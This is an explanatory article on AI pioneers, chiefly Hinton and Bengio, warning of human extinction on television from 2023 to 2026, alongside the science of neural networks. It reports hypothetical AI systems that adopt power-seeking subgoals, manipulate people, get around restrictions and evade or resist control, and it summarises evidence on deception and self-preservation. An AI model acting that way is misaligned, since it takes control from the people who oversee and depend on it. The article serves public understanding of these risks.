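# AI pioneers' warnings of human extinction on broadcast television, 2023 to 2026

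## The scientists, their prizes and the claim of extinction risk

Since March 2023, some of the scientists whose research made today's artificial intelligence possible have gone on television to warn that it could end human life. The two best known are Geoffrey Hinton, a British-Canadian at the University of Toronto, and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with them, has said on television that they are wrong. Demis Hassabis, who runs the AI laboratory Google DeepMind and holds a Nobel Prize, has talked about the danger while continuing to build the technology.

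The worry is much older. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, the computing pioneers Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised the possibility that people might lose control of intelligent machines. Television had also carried the warning before 2023. The physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC in 2014 that full artificial intelligence could end the human race, and the entrepreneur Elon Musk gave similar warnings in interviews around the same time. Unlike Hawking and Musk, Hinton and Bengio had devised the methods they were warning about.

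### Neural networks and how they learn

Those methods concern neural networks. In *They used physics to find patterns in information*, written for the Nobel Prize's website, Davour (2024) compared an ordinary computer program to a recipe. Someone writes out the steps and the machine follows them. This does not work for jobs that nobody can write out as steps, such as telling a cat from a squirrel in a photograph. A neural network learns the job from examples instead. It consists of many simple units, loosely modelled on brain cells, which are arranged in layers and pass numbers to one another along connections. Each connection multiplies the number passing along it by the connection's strength, known as its weight. The weights hold what the network has learned, so changing them changes what the network does.

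Learning, then, means correcting weights. Take the smallest possible case, a single connection with a weight of 0.5. The input is 2, so the output is 0.5 × 2 = 1. Suppose the right answer was 2. The output is too low by 1, and a bigger weight would have brought it closer. A standard rule is to multiply the error (1) by the input (2) and by a small step size (say 0.1), and to add the result to the old weight:

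new weight = 0.5 + (0.1 × 1 × 2) = 0.7

The output is now 0.7 × 2 = 1.4, which is off by only 0.6. A second correction raises the weight to 0.82 and the output to 1.64. With more corrections, the weight approaches 1, which gives the exact answer.

It is obvious which weight caused an error when there is only one connection, but not in a network with many layers, where an early weight affects the output only through the connections after it. Backpropagation starts from the error at the output and works backwards through the layers, calculating how much a small change in each weight would have changed the error. For instance, if a second connection with a weight of 3 stood between the first one and the output, a change to the first weight would have three times the effect on the output, and the calculation would have to include that.

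A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is a very large neural network that learns from text. It estimates how likely each possible next word in a passage is, and training then adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next word more likely. After many rounds of this, developers train the model further, partly on people's ratings of its answers. Davour compares a 1982 network with 30 units and 435 connections to current language models, which can have more than a trillion weights. Nobody sets these weights by hand or can tell from them alone what the model will do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the inner workings of these models as poorly understood, which is one reason their developers can be unsure how they will behave.

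### The four scientists

In March 2019 the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, named Hinton, Bengio and LeCun joint winners of the 2018 Turing Award. The award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing, comes with $1 million. ACM (2019) headed its announcement "Fathers of the Deep Learning Revolution". Deep learning is the training of networks with many layers. The press preferred "godfathers of AI", a nickname that Pringle (2023), in *One of A.I.'s 3 'godfathers' says he has regrets*, traces to the award.

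The name also reflects how long the three had persisted with neural networks. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book on an early kind of neural network, and many researchers took it to mean that the whole approach was worthless. "People thought I was just completely crazy," Hinton recalled in Communications of the ACM's *Neural Net Worth*, a 2019 article about the prize. LeCun remembered finding a paper of Hinton's that used coded language to avoid the taboo. According to ACM, the three were among a small group still committed to the idea by the early 2000s. By 2023 all three had been right once when most of their field was wrong, but they disagree about extinction, and their earlier success doesn't show who is right.

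Hinton, born in London in 1947, studied experimental psychology at Cambridge and took a doctorate in artificial intelligence at Edinburgh. In 1986, with David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams, he published a paper showing that backpropagation lets a neural network learn its own ways of representing data. He was not its only inventor. ACM credits LeCun with an early version, and SiliconANGLE's *Deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google, warns of AI risks* (2023) credits Hinton with making it popular. The wider field accepted neural networks in 2012, when Hinton and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, almost halved the error rate in ImageNet, a contest in recognising objects in photographs. Google bought their company the next year for $44 million, according to Prakash's *'The Godfather of A.I.' just quit Google* (2023), and Hinton split his time between Google and the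 university for the next decade.

Hinton won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024, well after his first warnings. He shared it with the physicist John Hopfield, who had built the 30-unit network of 1982. Hinton was recognized largely for the Boltzmann machine, a network he developed with Terrence Sejnowski in the 1980s. It uses an equation from nineteenth-century physics to learn which patterns are probable in a set of examples, and can then produce new patterns of the same sort.

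Bengio's work is the closest of the three to the chatbots. "A Neural Probabilistic Language Model", which he first presented in 2000 and published in a fuller version in 2003, described a network that learned language by predicting the next word. The network represented each word as a list of numbers, so that words with similar meanings could have similar lists. TIME credits the paper with laying the foundations of modern large language models. His group later introduced a form of "attention", a technique that lets a network give more weight to the most relevant parts of a text. Earlier, in the 1990s, he worked with LeCun at Bell Labs, and some of his research there went into a system for reading handwritten cheques. He has not won a Nobel Prize. Since 2023 he has moved much of his effort to safety. He chairs the International AI Safety Report, and in 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit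 trying to build AI that does not pursue goals of its own. Fortune put LawZero's starting funds at $30 million.

LeCun trained in Paris and worked under Hinton as a postdoctoral researcher. He developed the convolutional neural network, which looks for the same small features, such as edges, in every part of an image. In the late 1980s he was the first to train one on pictures of handwritten digits, and the uses of that system's descendants now include driver assistance and medical imaging. When the television debate began in 2023, he was a professor at New York University and chief AI scientist at Meta, the owner of Facebook.

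Hassabis belongs to a later generation and is not one of the "godfathers". He was a chess prodigy and video-game designer before he took a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience. He co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. He shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with his colleague John Jumper for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. The other half went to David Baker for designing new proteins. Hassabis's authority comes from running one of the few organisations deciding what to do with AI methods, whereas Hinton and Bengio can speak about where those methods came from.

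### Three claims in one warning

In May 2023 Hinton, Bengio and Hassabis signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that ranks "the risk of extinction from AI" with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. LeCun did not sign. Extinction risk here means the chance that AI causes the death of all humans. Broadcasters often use "existential risk" as a synonym, but that term is broader. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom included any outcome that permanently and drastically limits humanity's potential. A world in which people survive but never again decide their own future would count.

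Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across nearly all mental tasks, though experts disagree about the details. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which Bengio co-authored, sets the standard at a well-educated adult and scores AI on ten equally weighted abilities, including reasoning, mathematics and long-term memory. Hassabis has described AGI as a system able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects that wording because it takes humans as the measure of generality and leaves out physical skills such as moving around. Superintelligence would be more capable than AGI. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* describes it as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks"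 and calls for a ban on developing it until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Hinton signed the statement, as Bloomberg reported in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025).

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. It can be active, where the system evades or resists oversight, or passive, where people hand over so many decisions that they can no longer take them back. The television warnings are mostly about the active kind.

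A short interview tends to merge the separate claims that AI will surpass people, that people may lose control of it, and that everyone may die. Hinton made all three in a single conference appearance in May 2023, according to Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. He said that language models already knew far more than any one person. He feared that a system able to set its own subgoals, or intermediate steps toward a larger goal, would find that gaining control helps with almost anything. He also called it "quite conceivable" that humanity is a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence.

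An AI that surpasses people could still follow their instructions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three conditions for people to lose control of an AI: it must be able to undermine human control, it must tend to do so, and people must have deployed it somewhere that gives it the opportunity. Greater intelligence mainly affects the first condition. Bengio argued in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that even an AI that fell short of humans in some respects could do catastrophic harm if it could manipulate people or pay them to act for it.

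In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evidence that AI systems have these abilities and tendencies. They examined 19 studies of eight relevant properties, including strategic deception and self-preservation, and judged active loss of control "weakly plausible". That phrase rates the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the outcome. Most of the experiments used artificial settings, so their results may not carry over to ordinary use. The review also covers only systems available up to mid-2025, and models have become much more capable since then.

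The claim that loss of control would lead to extinction needs a further argument. Some experts think humanity could be either marginalised or killed, and a system that people could not switch off might have no reason to kill them all. Hinton himself said that it might keep people around for a while to run the power stations. Extinction could also happen without any loss of control, if someone ordered an obedient AI to help make a devastating weapon. Bengio has worried about this kind of malicious use as well as about loss of control.

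Two laureates who disagree about extinction on television may well agree about how intelligent AI will become. Suppose a viewer thinks it 90 per cent likely that AI will surpass people this century, 50 per cent likely that people would then lose control, and 20 per cent likely that everyone would die as a result. The chance of extinction by that route is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 9 per cent. Another viewer could agree with the first figure but put the other two at 5 per cent each, which gives about 0.2 per cent.

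### What Hinton and Bengio believed before 2023

Both men had long expected machines to reach human-level intelligence, but thought it was a long way off. Hinton told the New York Times in May 2023, in remarks quoted by SiliconANGLE, that he had believed it was "30 to 50 years or even longer away". Two months earlier he had told CBS that his old estimate was 20 to 50 years. These are recollections, and the difference between them suggests he had never held to a precise figure, but both put the problem decades away.

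In the 2019 article on the Turing Award, Bengio said that it "might take a very long time" to reach human-level AI, and that it would require new ideas about how learning works. LeCun remarked that the smartest systems had less common sense than a house cat. The dangers that the three winners raised in the article were more immediate. Hinton mentioned autonomous weapons, and LeCun mentioned surveillance and biased decisions by companies.

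In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, an essay of August 2023, Bengio put his earlier estimate at "decades to centuries". He had encountered the case for extinction risk well before he changed his mind. Around 2019 he read a draft of *Human Compatible*, a book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell about keeping control of superhuman AI. He followed its arguments but did not feel that they had much to do with his own work, and he admits to "somehow looking the other way". The systems in his laboratory were so much less competent than humans that he found it hard to see them as a threat, and he expected society to gain many benefits long before the danger arrived.

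The scientists mainly changed their view of how soon advanced AI would arrive. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its mistakes and found some, but within a month or two he was more impressed by its command of language. By August 2023 he was 90 per cent confident that human-level AI would arrive in 5 to 20 years. TIME reported the same range for Hinton, but for AI that outperforms humans at all tasks, a much higher standard than matching them.

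## Hinton leaves Google: the interviews of March to May 2023

Hinton first gave his shorter forecast on television while he still worked for Google. Brook Silva-Braga of CBS interviewed him on 1 March 2023 at the Vector Institute, an AI research centre in Toronto, according to the Lifeboat Foundation (2023). The network aired the piece on 25 March (CBS, 2023). OpenAI had released GPT-4, a much stronger model than the one behind the original ChatGPT, between those dates, so viewers heard an opinion of chatbots that Hinton had given before its release.

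### "Not inconceivable"

Much of the piece had nothing to do with extinction. Hinton compared AI to the Industrial Revolution, electricity "or maybe the wheel" (CBS News, *"Godfather Of Artificial Intelligence" Weighs In*, 2023). He also remembered the years when other researchers thought his work was nonsense. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere whom Hinton had mentored, told the programme that the technology of the time did not naturally lead to AGI.

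The question about extinction came almost 28 minutes into the full conversation. In the two minutes before it, Hinton said that general-purpose AI might be 20 years away or less, and that he could no longer completely rule out five years. Silva-Braga asked whether such AI could be massively dangerous, since nobody knows what a system so much smarter than people would do. That concerned Hinton "a bit", but he soon turned to politics. He was not confident that Vladimir Putin would use AI to help people, and he thought Putin would use autonomous weapons right away if he had them.

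Silva-Braga then asked about the chances of AI "just wiping out humanity", and whether they could put a number on it. He told Hinton he could laugh the question off or not answer. Hinton put the figure somewhere between 0 and 100 per cent, laughed, and said, "I think it's not inconceivable. That's all I'll say." He added that if people were sensible, they would try to develop AI so that it did not wipe them out, but he worried about a political system in which "it needs everybody to be sensible".

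CBS was among the first to shorten this answer. In an article published the day the interview aired, it reduced the answer to "not inconceivable" and "that's all I'll say". CBS also reported Hinton's concern that AI could give a few companies or governments enormous power, but as a separate and bigger issue. In the interview, politics was his reason for doubting that people would avoid the disaster.

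Other outlets left out more of what Hinton said. RICentral's *Artificial intelligence 'godfather' on AI possibly wiping out humanity* had the short quotation in its headline and nothing about politics in the text. BGR's *AI Pioneer Admits There Is A Small Chance* reported that he conceded a "small chance" of extinction, but Hinton never said the chance was small. "Not inconceivable" only rules out zero, so it could describe a risk of one in a thousand or one in two, and he had just joked that the answer might be anywhere on the scale. Depending on the headline, readers could be alarmed or reassured without learning that he had declined to give an estimate.

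The full answer also differs in emphasis from what he said in May. In March he worried mainly about people's behaviour, and he named Putin before anyone mentioned extinction. By May he was telling interviewers that the main danger was AI taking control for itself. He may have changed his mind, since he told PBS on 9 May that he had become convinced only "a couple months ago" that digital systems learn better than brains do. Working at Google may also have affected what he said in March. He told PBS NewsHour that people who work for a company tend to censor themselves, although he denied that Google had stopped him from speaking.

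### The first week of May

The New York Times broke the news of his departure on Monday 1 May, in a story by Cade Metz. Other outlets mostly picked up the near-term dangers from it. Prakash lists fake content that could leave ordinary people unable "to know what is true anymore", job losses beyond "drudge work", and "bad actors" using AI for bad things. But the Times interview also covered machines becoming smarter than people, and Hinton told the paper that companies should not scale the technology up further until they understood whether they could control it.

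Accounts of when Hinton resigned differ slightly. He told Google of his decision in March, according to Popular Science's *'Godfather of AI' quits Google to talk openly about the dangers*, while Daily Times' *AI pioneer quits Google to warn about the technology's dangers* dates his resignation to the last week of April. Both could be right if he gave notice first and left later. He also cited his age, telling the BBC, "I'm 75, so it's time to retire."

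Hinton objected to part of the Times story on the day it came out. In a tweet reproduced in Hypebeast's *"Godfather of AI" Resigns From Role At Google* (2023), he wrote that Metz "implies that I left Google so that I could criticize Google". He said he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider the effect on the company, and that Google had "acted very responsibly". He had already called Google a "proper steward" of the technology in the Times interview. He later told PBS that "everybody" wanted to say he had left because Google was doing bad things, which was "more or less the opposite of the truth". He added that his praise for Google would be more credible now that he no longer worked there.

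Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, gave Prakash a statement thanking Hinton for "foundational breakthroughs" and a decade of contributions. He said Google remained committed to "a responsible approach to AI" and was learning to understand "emerging risks". In the statement, Dean did not argue with Hinton or address whether AI might escape human control.

Some coverage attributed other people's words to Hinton. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) quotes him as telling the Times that AI poses "profound risks to society and humanity". The phrase comes from the open letter of March 2023, which called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Hinton had not signed that letter, and he explained why on CNN the week DW's article appeared and on PBS the week after.

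Ben Lazarus of the Spectator was due to meet Hinton ten minutes after the Times story appeared. Lazarus (2023), in *The godfather of AI*, reported that Hinton had been unable to sleep for months and had compared the new systems to aliens whom people had failed to notice because they speak such good English. Hinton also spoke to the BBC that Monday, 1 May. CNN interviewed him on Tuesday, and MIT Technology Review published an interview the same day. On Wednesday he spoke by video to a conference run by that magazine, where he said of the control problem, "I'm not sure there is a solution" (Fortune, 2023). PBS NewsHour interviewed him on Friday, and PBS aired a much longer conversation with him the next Tuesday.

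### What the first interviewers asked

The BBC's video page dated the interview to Monday, but Taylor (2023), in *'The Godfather of A.I.' warns of 'nightmare scenario'*, placed it on Tuesday, when much of the coverage appeared. In an early version of the story, carried by RNZ (2023), the interview opens with Hinton saying he could now "just speak freely" about the dangers, some of which were "quite scary". According to the BBC's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google*, he thought chatbots were not yet more intelligent than people but soon might be. He said GPT-4 already had far more general knowledge than any person and could do simple reasoning.

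The BBC then asked Hinton to expand on his remark to the Times about bad actors. He described "just a kind of worst-case scenario" in which a leader such as Putin gave robots the ability to create their own subgoals, and the robots might eventually arrive at the subgoal "I need to get more power". The scenario starts as misuse, with a person's reckless decision, and ends as takeover, with machines pursuing power for themselves. Taylor quoted the whole answer, but the article's headline left out the human culprit, and its opening sentence was about "chatbots like ChatGPT" beginning to seek power. Hinton had been talking about robots that someone had deliberately given the ability to create subgoals.

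Hinton did not want AI development to stop. He told the BBC that AI would bring many more benefits than risks in the shorter term, and that if the United States stopped, China "would just get a big lead". He said he was an expert on the science, not policy, and that governments had to make sure developers put "a lot of thought into how to stop it going rogue".

Tapper was blunter, beginning his interview on CNN's *The Lead with Jake Tapper* (2023) by asking, "How could it kill humans?" Hinton replied that a much smarter AI would be very good at manipulation, having learned it from people, and that because it could program, it would find ways around the restrictions people placed on it. Korn's *Why the 'Godfather of AI' decided he had to 'blow the whistle'* also quotes him as saying that there are "very few examples" of less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones. (CNN's rush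 transcript drops the "very", which almost reverses the meaning.) Hinton explained how people might lose control but not why an AI in control would kill anyone, and Tapper did not ask him again.

Tapper then asked whether the answer was to pull the plug or add restrictions. Hinton said it was not clear that people could solve the problem, and that he had no solution but wanted "a big effort" to look for one. He said he had not signed the pause letter because researchers in China would carry on if those in America stopped, and because it was very hard to verify who was still working.

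Tapper also brought up Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher who had raised concerns at Google and, in Tapper's words, "was forced out". He asked whether Hinton wished he had given more support to whistleblowers like her. Hinton did not answer directly, but said their concerns were different from his and not "as existentially serious" as AI taking over. Tapper played a clip of Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, who feared that people would use AI for "really evil purposes". Hinton agreed briefly before returning to the risk of AI taking over. Asked what regulation should look like, he said he was no expert, just a scientist who wanted to "sort of blow the whistle".

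On PBS NewsHour, Geoff Bennett's second question was what the risks were. Hinton listed them in a clearer order than in any of the other interviews, according to the transcript Bennett and Cuevas published as *'Godfather of AI' discusses dangers the developing technologies pose to society*. He began with fake news, followed by online content that makes people angry and divides them, and then unemployment, where he worried that only the rich would gain from higher productivity. He mentioned bias and discrimination as risks that many other people discuss. "I want to talk about a different risk," he said, and moved on to superintelligent AI taking control.

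Bennett asked why an AI would want to do that, and whether it would need to be sentient. Hinton set sentience aside and gave the example of a person who wants to reach the airport and adopts finding a taxi as a subgoal. In the same way, he said, an AI with a perfectly reasonable goal could adopt gaining power as a subgoal and start manipulating people into giving it more. This scenario involves neither malice nor a bad actor. When Bennett later asked whether the problem was the technology or the people behind it, Hinton said it was both. He said defence departments were among those developing AI, and some of them would like to build systems that "kill people of a particular kind".

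Bennett also raised the criticism that talk of a dystopian future distracts from misinformation, fraud and discrimination. Hinton said he did not want to distract from these problems and that people should work on them too. His reason for adding AI takeover to the list was that he expected countries to cooperate on it.

### The long conversation on PBS

The interview of 9 May ran for about 18 minutes, long enough for Hinton to explain why he had changed his mind. It appeared on Christiane Amanpour's programme on PBS and CNN International, in a 55-minute edition that also featured a Russian opposition politician and a Swiss climate campaign (PBS, 2023). Amanpour introduced Hinton as someone who believed that the threat from AI "might be even more urgent than climate change". Hari Sreenivasan then interviewed him, and PBS's *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of the "Existential Threat" of AI* (2023) includes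 the full transcript.

Sreenivasan began with the science, asking whether computers had learned in the way Hinton once expected, whether there had been a tipping point, and what chatbots do. In his replies, Hinton argued that copies of a digital system can share what they learn far faster than people can. They did not discuss the dangers until Sreenivasan compared the threat to office workers with the arrival of industrial robots in the 1980s and 1990s.

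Hinton used that question about jobs to separate the dangers. He named the "existential threat" first, meaning that AI would become more intelligent than people and take control. He said job losses "would be great" in a decent society, because everyone would be better off, but in practice the rich might get richer and the poor poorer, which he blamed on how people organise society. The third danger was fake videos, voices and images. He said governments should treat these like counterfeit money, with ten-year prison sentences for making an AI video without labelling it. He said he had discussed this with Senator Bernie Sanders, who liked the idea.

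Sreenivasan wondered whether governments would have enough incentive to agree on rules, and said the genie seemed to be out of the bottle. Hinton asked what he meant by the genie, and said that if it was fake news, it was already partly out. "But that's not the main thing I'm talking about," he said, and returned to the risk of AI taking over.

He was more hopeful about cooperation on takeover than on any of the other dangers. He argued that China, America and Europe would all lose if AI took control, just as everyone would have lost a nuclear war, which the two sides in the Cold War had worked together to prevent. He had used the same comparison on CNN and NewsHour. His argument depends on a shared interest in avoiding takeover being enough to secure cooperation. But each country or company could still hope to gain by moving faster than the others while adding only a little to the total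 risk, and an agreement would need some way to catch those who broke it. Hinton had told CNN a week earlier that a pause would be hard to verify.

Hinton's answer to the control problem was for the people building these systems to run "lots of little experiments" as they went along. He said programmers quickly learn from experience how much they have misunderstood, and he did not think anyone could leave the matter to philosophers. He told Sreenivasan that 99 per cent of the money went into developing AI and 1 per cent into its dangers, and that the split should be "more like 50-50". He gave no source for the 99 per cent figure, which sounds like a rough impression. He thought the pause letter had been a good way to get media attention, but that a pause was unrealistic because AI was too useful in medicine, solar energy and weather forecasting for anyone to stop it.

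These positions are not entirely consistent. Hinton told the Times that companies should not scale up until they knew whether they could control the technology, yet he told the BBC that same week that development should continue. He may have meant that companies ought to wait but would not. He also gave different answers about who should act, naming government on the BBC and the technology companies on CNN. The PBS conversation mostly resolves this difference, since he said there that governments would have to deal with fakes, while control of superintelligence would depend mainly on researchers inside the companies.

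Hinton talked about people disappearing only in his last answer. Sreenivasan asked whether he was optimistic, and Hinton said it would be foolish to be either optimistic or pessimistic. He said it was possible that nobody would be able to control superintelligent systems, and possible that "in a few hundred years' time there won't be any people". He compared prediction to looking into fog, where you see clearly for a short distance and then not at all, and put the limit at about five years.

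### How much time each danger received

The table shows roughly what share of Hinton's own words in the transcripts went to each danger, including what he thought people should do about it. CNN's time marks suggest its interview lasted about four and a half minutes, and PBS NewsHour's *'Godfather of AI' on dangers technology poses to society* (2023) lists its segment as 8 minutes 26 seconds long.

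| Interview | Length | Takeover by AI | Misuse by people | False or divisive content | Job loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, 2 May | about 4½ min | about 90% | about 6% | none | none |
| PBS NewsHour, 5 May | 8 min 26 s | about 55% | about 5% | about 3% | about 4% |
| PBS, 9 May | about 18 min | about 25% | none separately | about 15% | about 2% |

The remaining words were about how the systems work, their benefits and Google. Sorting the words by topic took judgement, particularly on 9 May, when Hinton's remarks about election manipulation concerned both fake content and the people who spread it. At a normal speaking pace, he spent a little over two minutes discussing takeover on CNN and three to four minutes discussing it on each PBS programme. He spent about two minutes on fake content on 9 May, and less than 20 seconds on job losses in any one interview. The time he spent on job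 losses on 9 May was about a quarter of what he spent on an example about why people think of cats as female and dogs as male.

The BBC's written report consists of extracts, so it doesn't reliably show how the interview time was divided. In those extracts, the danger Hinton describes most fully is the one involving Putin's robots. Some viewers would have seen only a 48-second clip of the same interview, which The Independent published under the title *AI 'godfather' warns of 'existential risk' of robotic intelligence after quitting Google*.

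Hinton had put takeover at the centre of every interview for which there is a transcript, and had repeatedly told interviewers that it was different from the other dangers. Allyn (2023) still confused them in a radio report for NPR on 28 May. Allyn played a recording of Hinton warning that machines smarter than people "might get bad motives and take control", then told listeners that Hinton wasn't talking about a robot invasion of the White House, but about something more like sophisticated disinformation campaigns that could interfere with elections. Hinton did worry about such campaigns, but they need a person to run them, and in the recording he was warning about the machines' own motives.

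### Did Hinton regret his life's work?

Prakash wrote in a 1 May headline that Hinton said he "regrets his life's work", and the BBC reported that he "now regretted his work". Other outlets reported the same Times interview more carefully. Popular Science wrote that "a part of him" had regrets, and Smithsonian Magazine's *The 'Godfather of A.I.' Now Warns of Its Dangers* said that he "partly regrets" the advance. CBS News did not mention regret in its headline, *"Godfather of artificial intelligence" leaves Google*.

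The coverage paraphrased Hinton's regret but quoted him directly as saying that he consoled himself "with the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't. His need for consolation suggests that he was troubled, and by calling his reason an excuse he seems to admit that it doesn't settle the matter. But he did not say that he would have chosen a different career. Prakash connected the regret to misuse by bad actors, so treating it as a verdict on the risk of extinction would be reading too much into it.

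None of the three American television interviewers asked Hinton whether he regretted the research. Tapper came closest with the question about Google's whistleblowers. Sreenivasan invited Hinton to look back over his life's work but also asked whether humanity would rise to the challenge, and Hinton answered the second question.

His later position was firmer. In October 2023, he told CBS's 60 Minutes that he had no regrets, because of the good the technology could do, according to the University of Toronto's *Humanity is at a 'turning point' with AI*. A New Yorker interviewer who had spent time with him at his house on an island in Lake Huron also said, in WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*, that Hinton doesn't regret what he did. Hinton may have become more comfortable with his past over those months, or the headlines may have exaggerated his discomfort. He may also have been troubled by where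 his work was leading and still thought that it was reasonable to do it at the time.

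## Hinton's argument that digital intelligence will surpass the brain

For about 50 years Hinton assumed that AI would get better as it became more like the brain. In spring 2023 he began telling interviewers that digital systems might already learn better than brains do, and he gave PBS three reasons. First, Google's chatbot PaLM could explain why his jokes were funny, which he had been using as a test of understanding. Second, chatbots knew far more than any person, even though they had only about a hundredth as many connections as a brain. Third, copies of a digital system could share what they had learned almost instantly. He covered this in about a minute on air, then gave the reasoning at length on 25 May in a Cambridge lecture, "Two Paths to Intelligence". The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023) includes his summary of the lecture.

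### Mortal and digital computation

The two paths are ways of building a machine that learns. Manufacturers make digital computers so precisely that a program gives the same result on any suitable machine. People can therefore save a neural network's weights and load them onto new hardware if the old hardware breaks. Hinton called such a model "immortal" in the abstract for a later talk, *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023). This precision requires expensive factories and a lot of energy.

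The other path accepts imprecise hardware. An analog machine might store a weight as the electrical resistance of a tiny component and multiply by passing a current through it, which takes very little power. No two components would be quite alike, but a machine that learns can compensate for its own irregularities. But weights that suit one machine would be wrong for another. The knowledge is lost when the hardware fails, so Hinton calls this "mortal" computation. Brains are mortal in this sense. Even if surgeons could measure every connection strength in a physicist's brain, the numbers would be useless in a student's brain, where the cells have different connections and behave differently.

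Hinton had drawn this contrast in a late 2022 paper on his forward-forward algorithm, when he was still looking for ways to make brain-like machines learn. Backpropagation does not suit such machines, because working backwards from an error requires an accurate model of what each part of the hardware did on the way forward. An engineer could instead change one connection slightly, check whether the answers improve, and keep the change if they do. In a late 2025 interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*, Hinton said this would work eventually, but that with a billion connections backpropagation is a billion times faster. The forward-forward algorithm is meant to avoid both problems. The network runs forward twice, once on real data and once on false data, and each layer adjusts its own weights to respond strongly to the real data and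 weakly to the false, so no error has to travel backwards.

By the time of the Cambridge lecture, Hinton thought backpropagation scaled up much better than any method yet found for analog hardware. *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) similarly describes many brain-inspired methods as "not necessarily competitive with backprop on digital hardware", though it suggests special hardware might make them fast and cheap. Hinton was working on the rival analog approach when he reached his conclusion, which counts in his favour. But evolution may have given the brain a good learning method that researchers haven't found. Hinton told Mounk that nobody knows how the brain works out which connections to strengthen, and that this was probably the most important question in neuroscience.

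### How copies share what they learn

The argument about copies does not depend on the answer. Suppose a company runs three copies of a network, and one weight is 0.5 in all of them. Each copy processes different text, so backpropagation gives each a different correction for that weight: +0.20, +0.10 and −0.06. The computers average the corrections, which gives +0.08, and set the weight to 0.58 in every copy. They do the same for all the other weights. Each copy now reflects all three texts, although it has processed only one, and because the copies are still identical, they can repeat the process with new text. Hinton called the averaging "very democratic" in a podcast interview quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*. His example on PBS had 10,000 copies.

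People can't share knowledge by averaging the connections in their brains. A teacher produces sentences, and the pupil's brain has to change its own connections until the pupil can give similar answers. AI developers do something comparable, called distillation, when they train a small network to mimic the predictions of a large one. In One Decision's podcast interview *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025), Hinton said that the Chinese company DeepSeek had probably trained its models this way. Digital systems can therefore learn from one another by imitation, as people do, but identical copies can also average their connections, which is much faster.

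Hinton told PBS that copies of an AI model exchange trillions of bits a second, while people exchange hundreds. Bengio, who adopted the argument after hearing of the Cambridge lecture, put speech at only 39 bits a second. That figure comes from a study of 17 languages, which CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates* explains. Researchers estimated how hard it is to guess the next syllable in each language. A syllable carries 5 bits if guessing it is like choosing among 32 equally likely possibilities, and 8 bits if there are 256. They then multiplied the bits per syllable by the number of syllables spoken per second. Languages with less information in each syllable tend to be spoken faster, so all of them convey information at about the same rate.

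Now take a network with a trillion weights, each stored as a 16-bit number, and a connection between computers that carries 400 billion bits a second:

size of the network = 1 trillion × 16 = 16 trillion bits

time over the connection = 16 trillion ÷ 400 billion = 40 seconds

time at the speed of speech = 16 trillion ÷ 39 = about 410 billion seconds, or 13,000 years

The connection is about ten billion times faster than speech. Hinton estimates that a human life lasts roughly two billion seconds. Someone who talked nonstop for that long would produce 78 billion bits, which the connection could carry in a fifth of a second.

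These are raw bits, though, which are not the same as useful knowledge. An untrained network with random weights would also take 40 seconds to send, and it would contain no knowledge. By contrast, "the bridge is out" takes about a second to say and can save a driver's life, because the driver already knows what bridges are for. The ratio of ten billion describes the speed of the channel and doesn't mean that copies learn ten billion times faster than students.

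Averaging also has limits. If each copy's correction contains some random error, averaging 10,000 corrections reduces that error by a factor of 100, the square root of 10,000. Each training step becomes more reliable, but the copies together learn far less than 10,000 times as much as one copy would, and beyond some point extra copies add little. The copies also have to stay nearly identical, because two networks trained separately may store similar knowledge in different places, and averaging their weights would usually destroy what both had learned.

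Hinton put the claim most simply at the conference in May 2023, when he said that "whenever one [model] learns anything, all the others know it", as Brown quotes him. This describes training, but chatbots of that time did not normally change their weights while talking to the public, so a correction from one user did not reach the copies talking to other users.

It might be fairer to compare the copies with humanity as a whole than with one person. People also learn from different experiences and pool the results, and a single book can teach millions. Hinton's answer was that each reader has to learn the material all over again. He told the conference that if he learned a lot about quantum mechanics, getting someone else to understand it would be "a long, painful process". He seems right about this. A group of copies can take in far more text than any person could read, and every copy then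 benefits from all of it. It is less clear that the copies would reason better than people or discover more.

Bengio drew the strongest conclusion. He wrote that if AI systems ever have the principles behind human-level intelligence, they will automatically surpass it, because digital hardware lets them calculate exactly and share knowledge so quickly. This would hold even if the brain had the better learning method, but developers would first have to find those principles.

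### A trillion connections against 100 trillion

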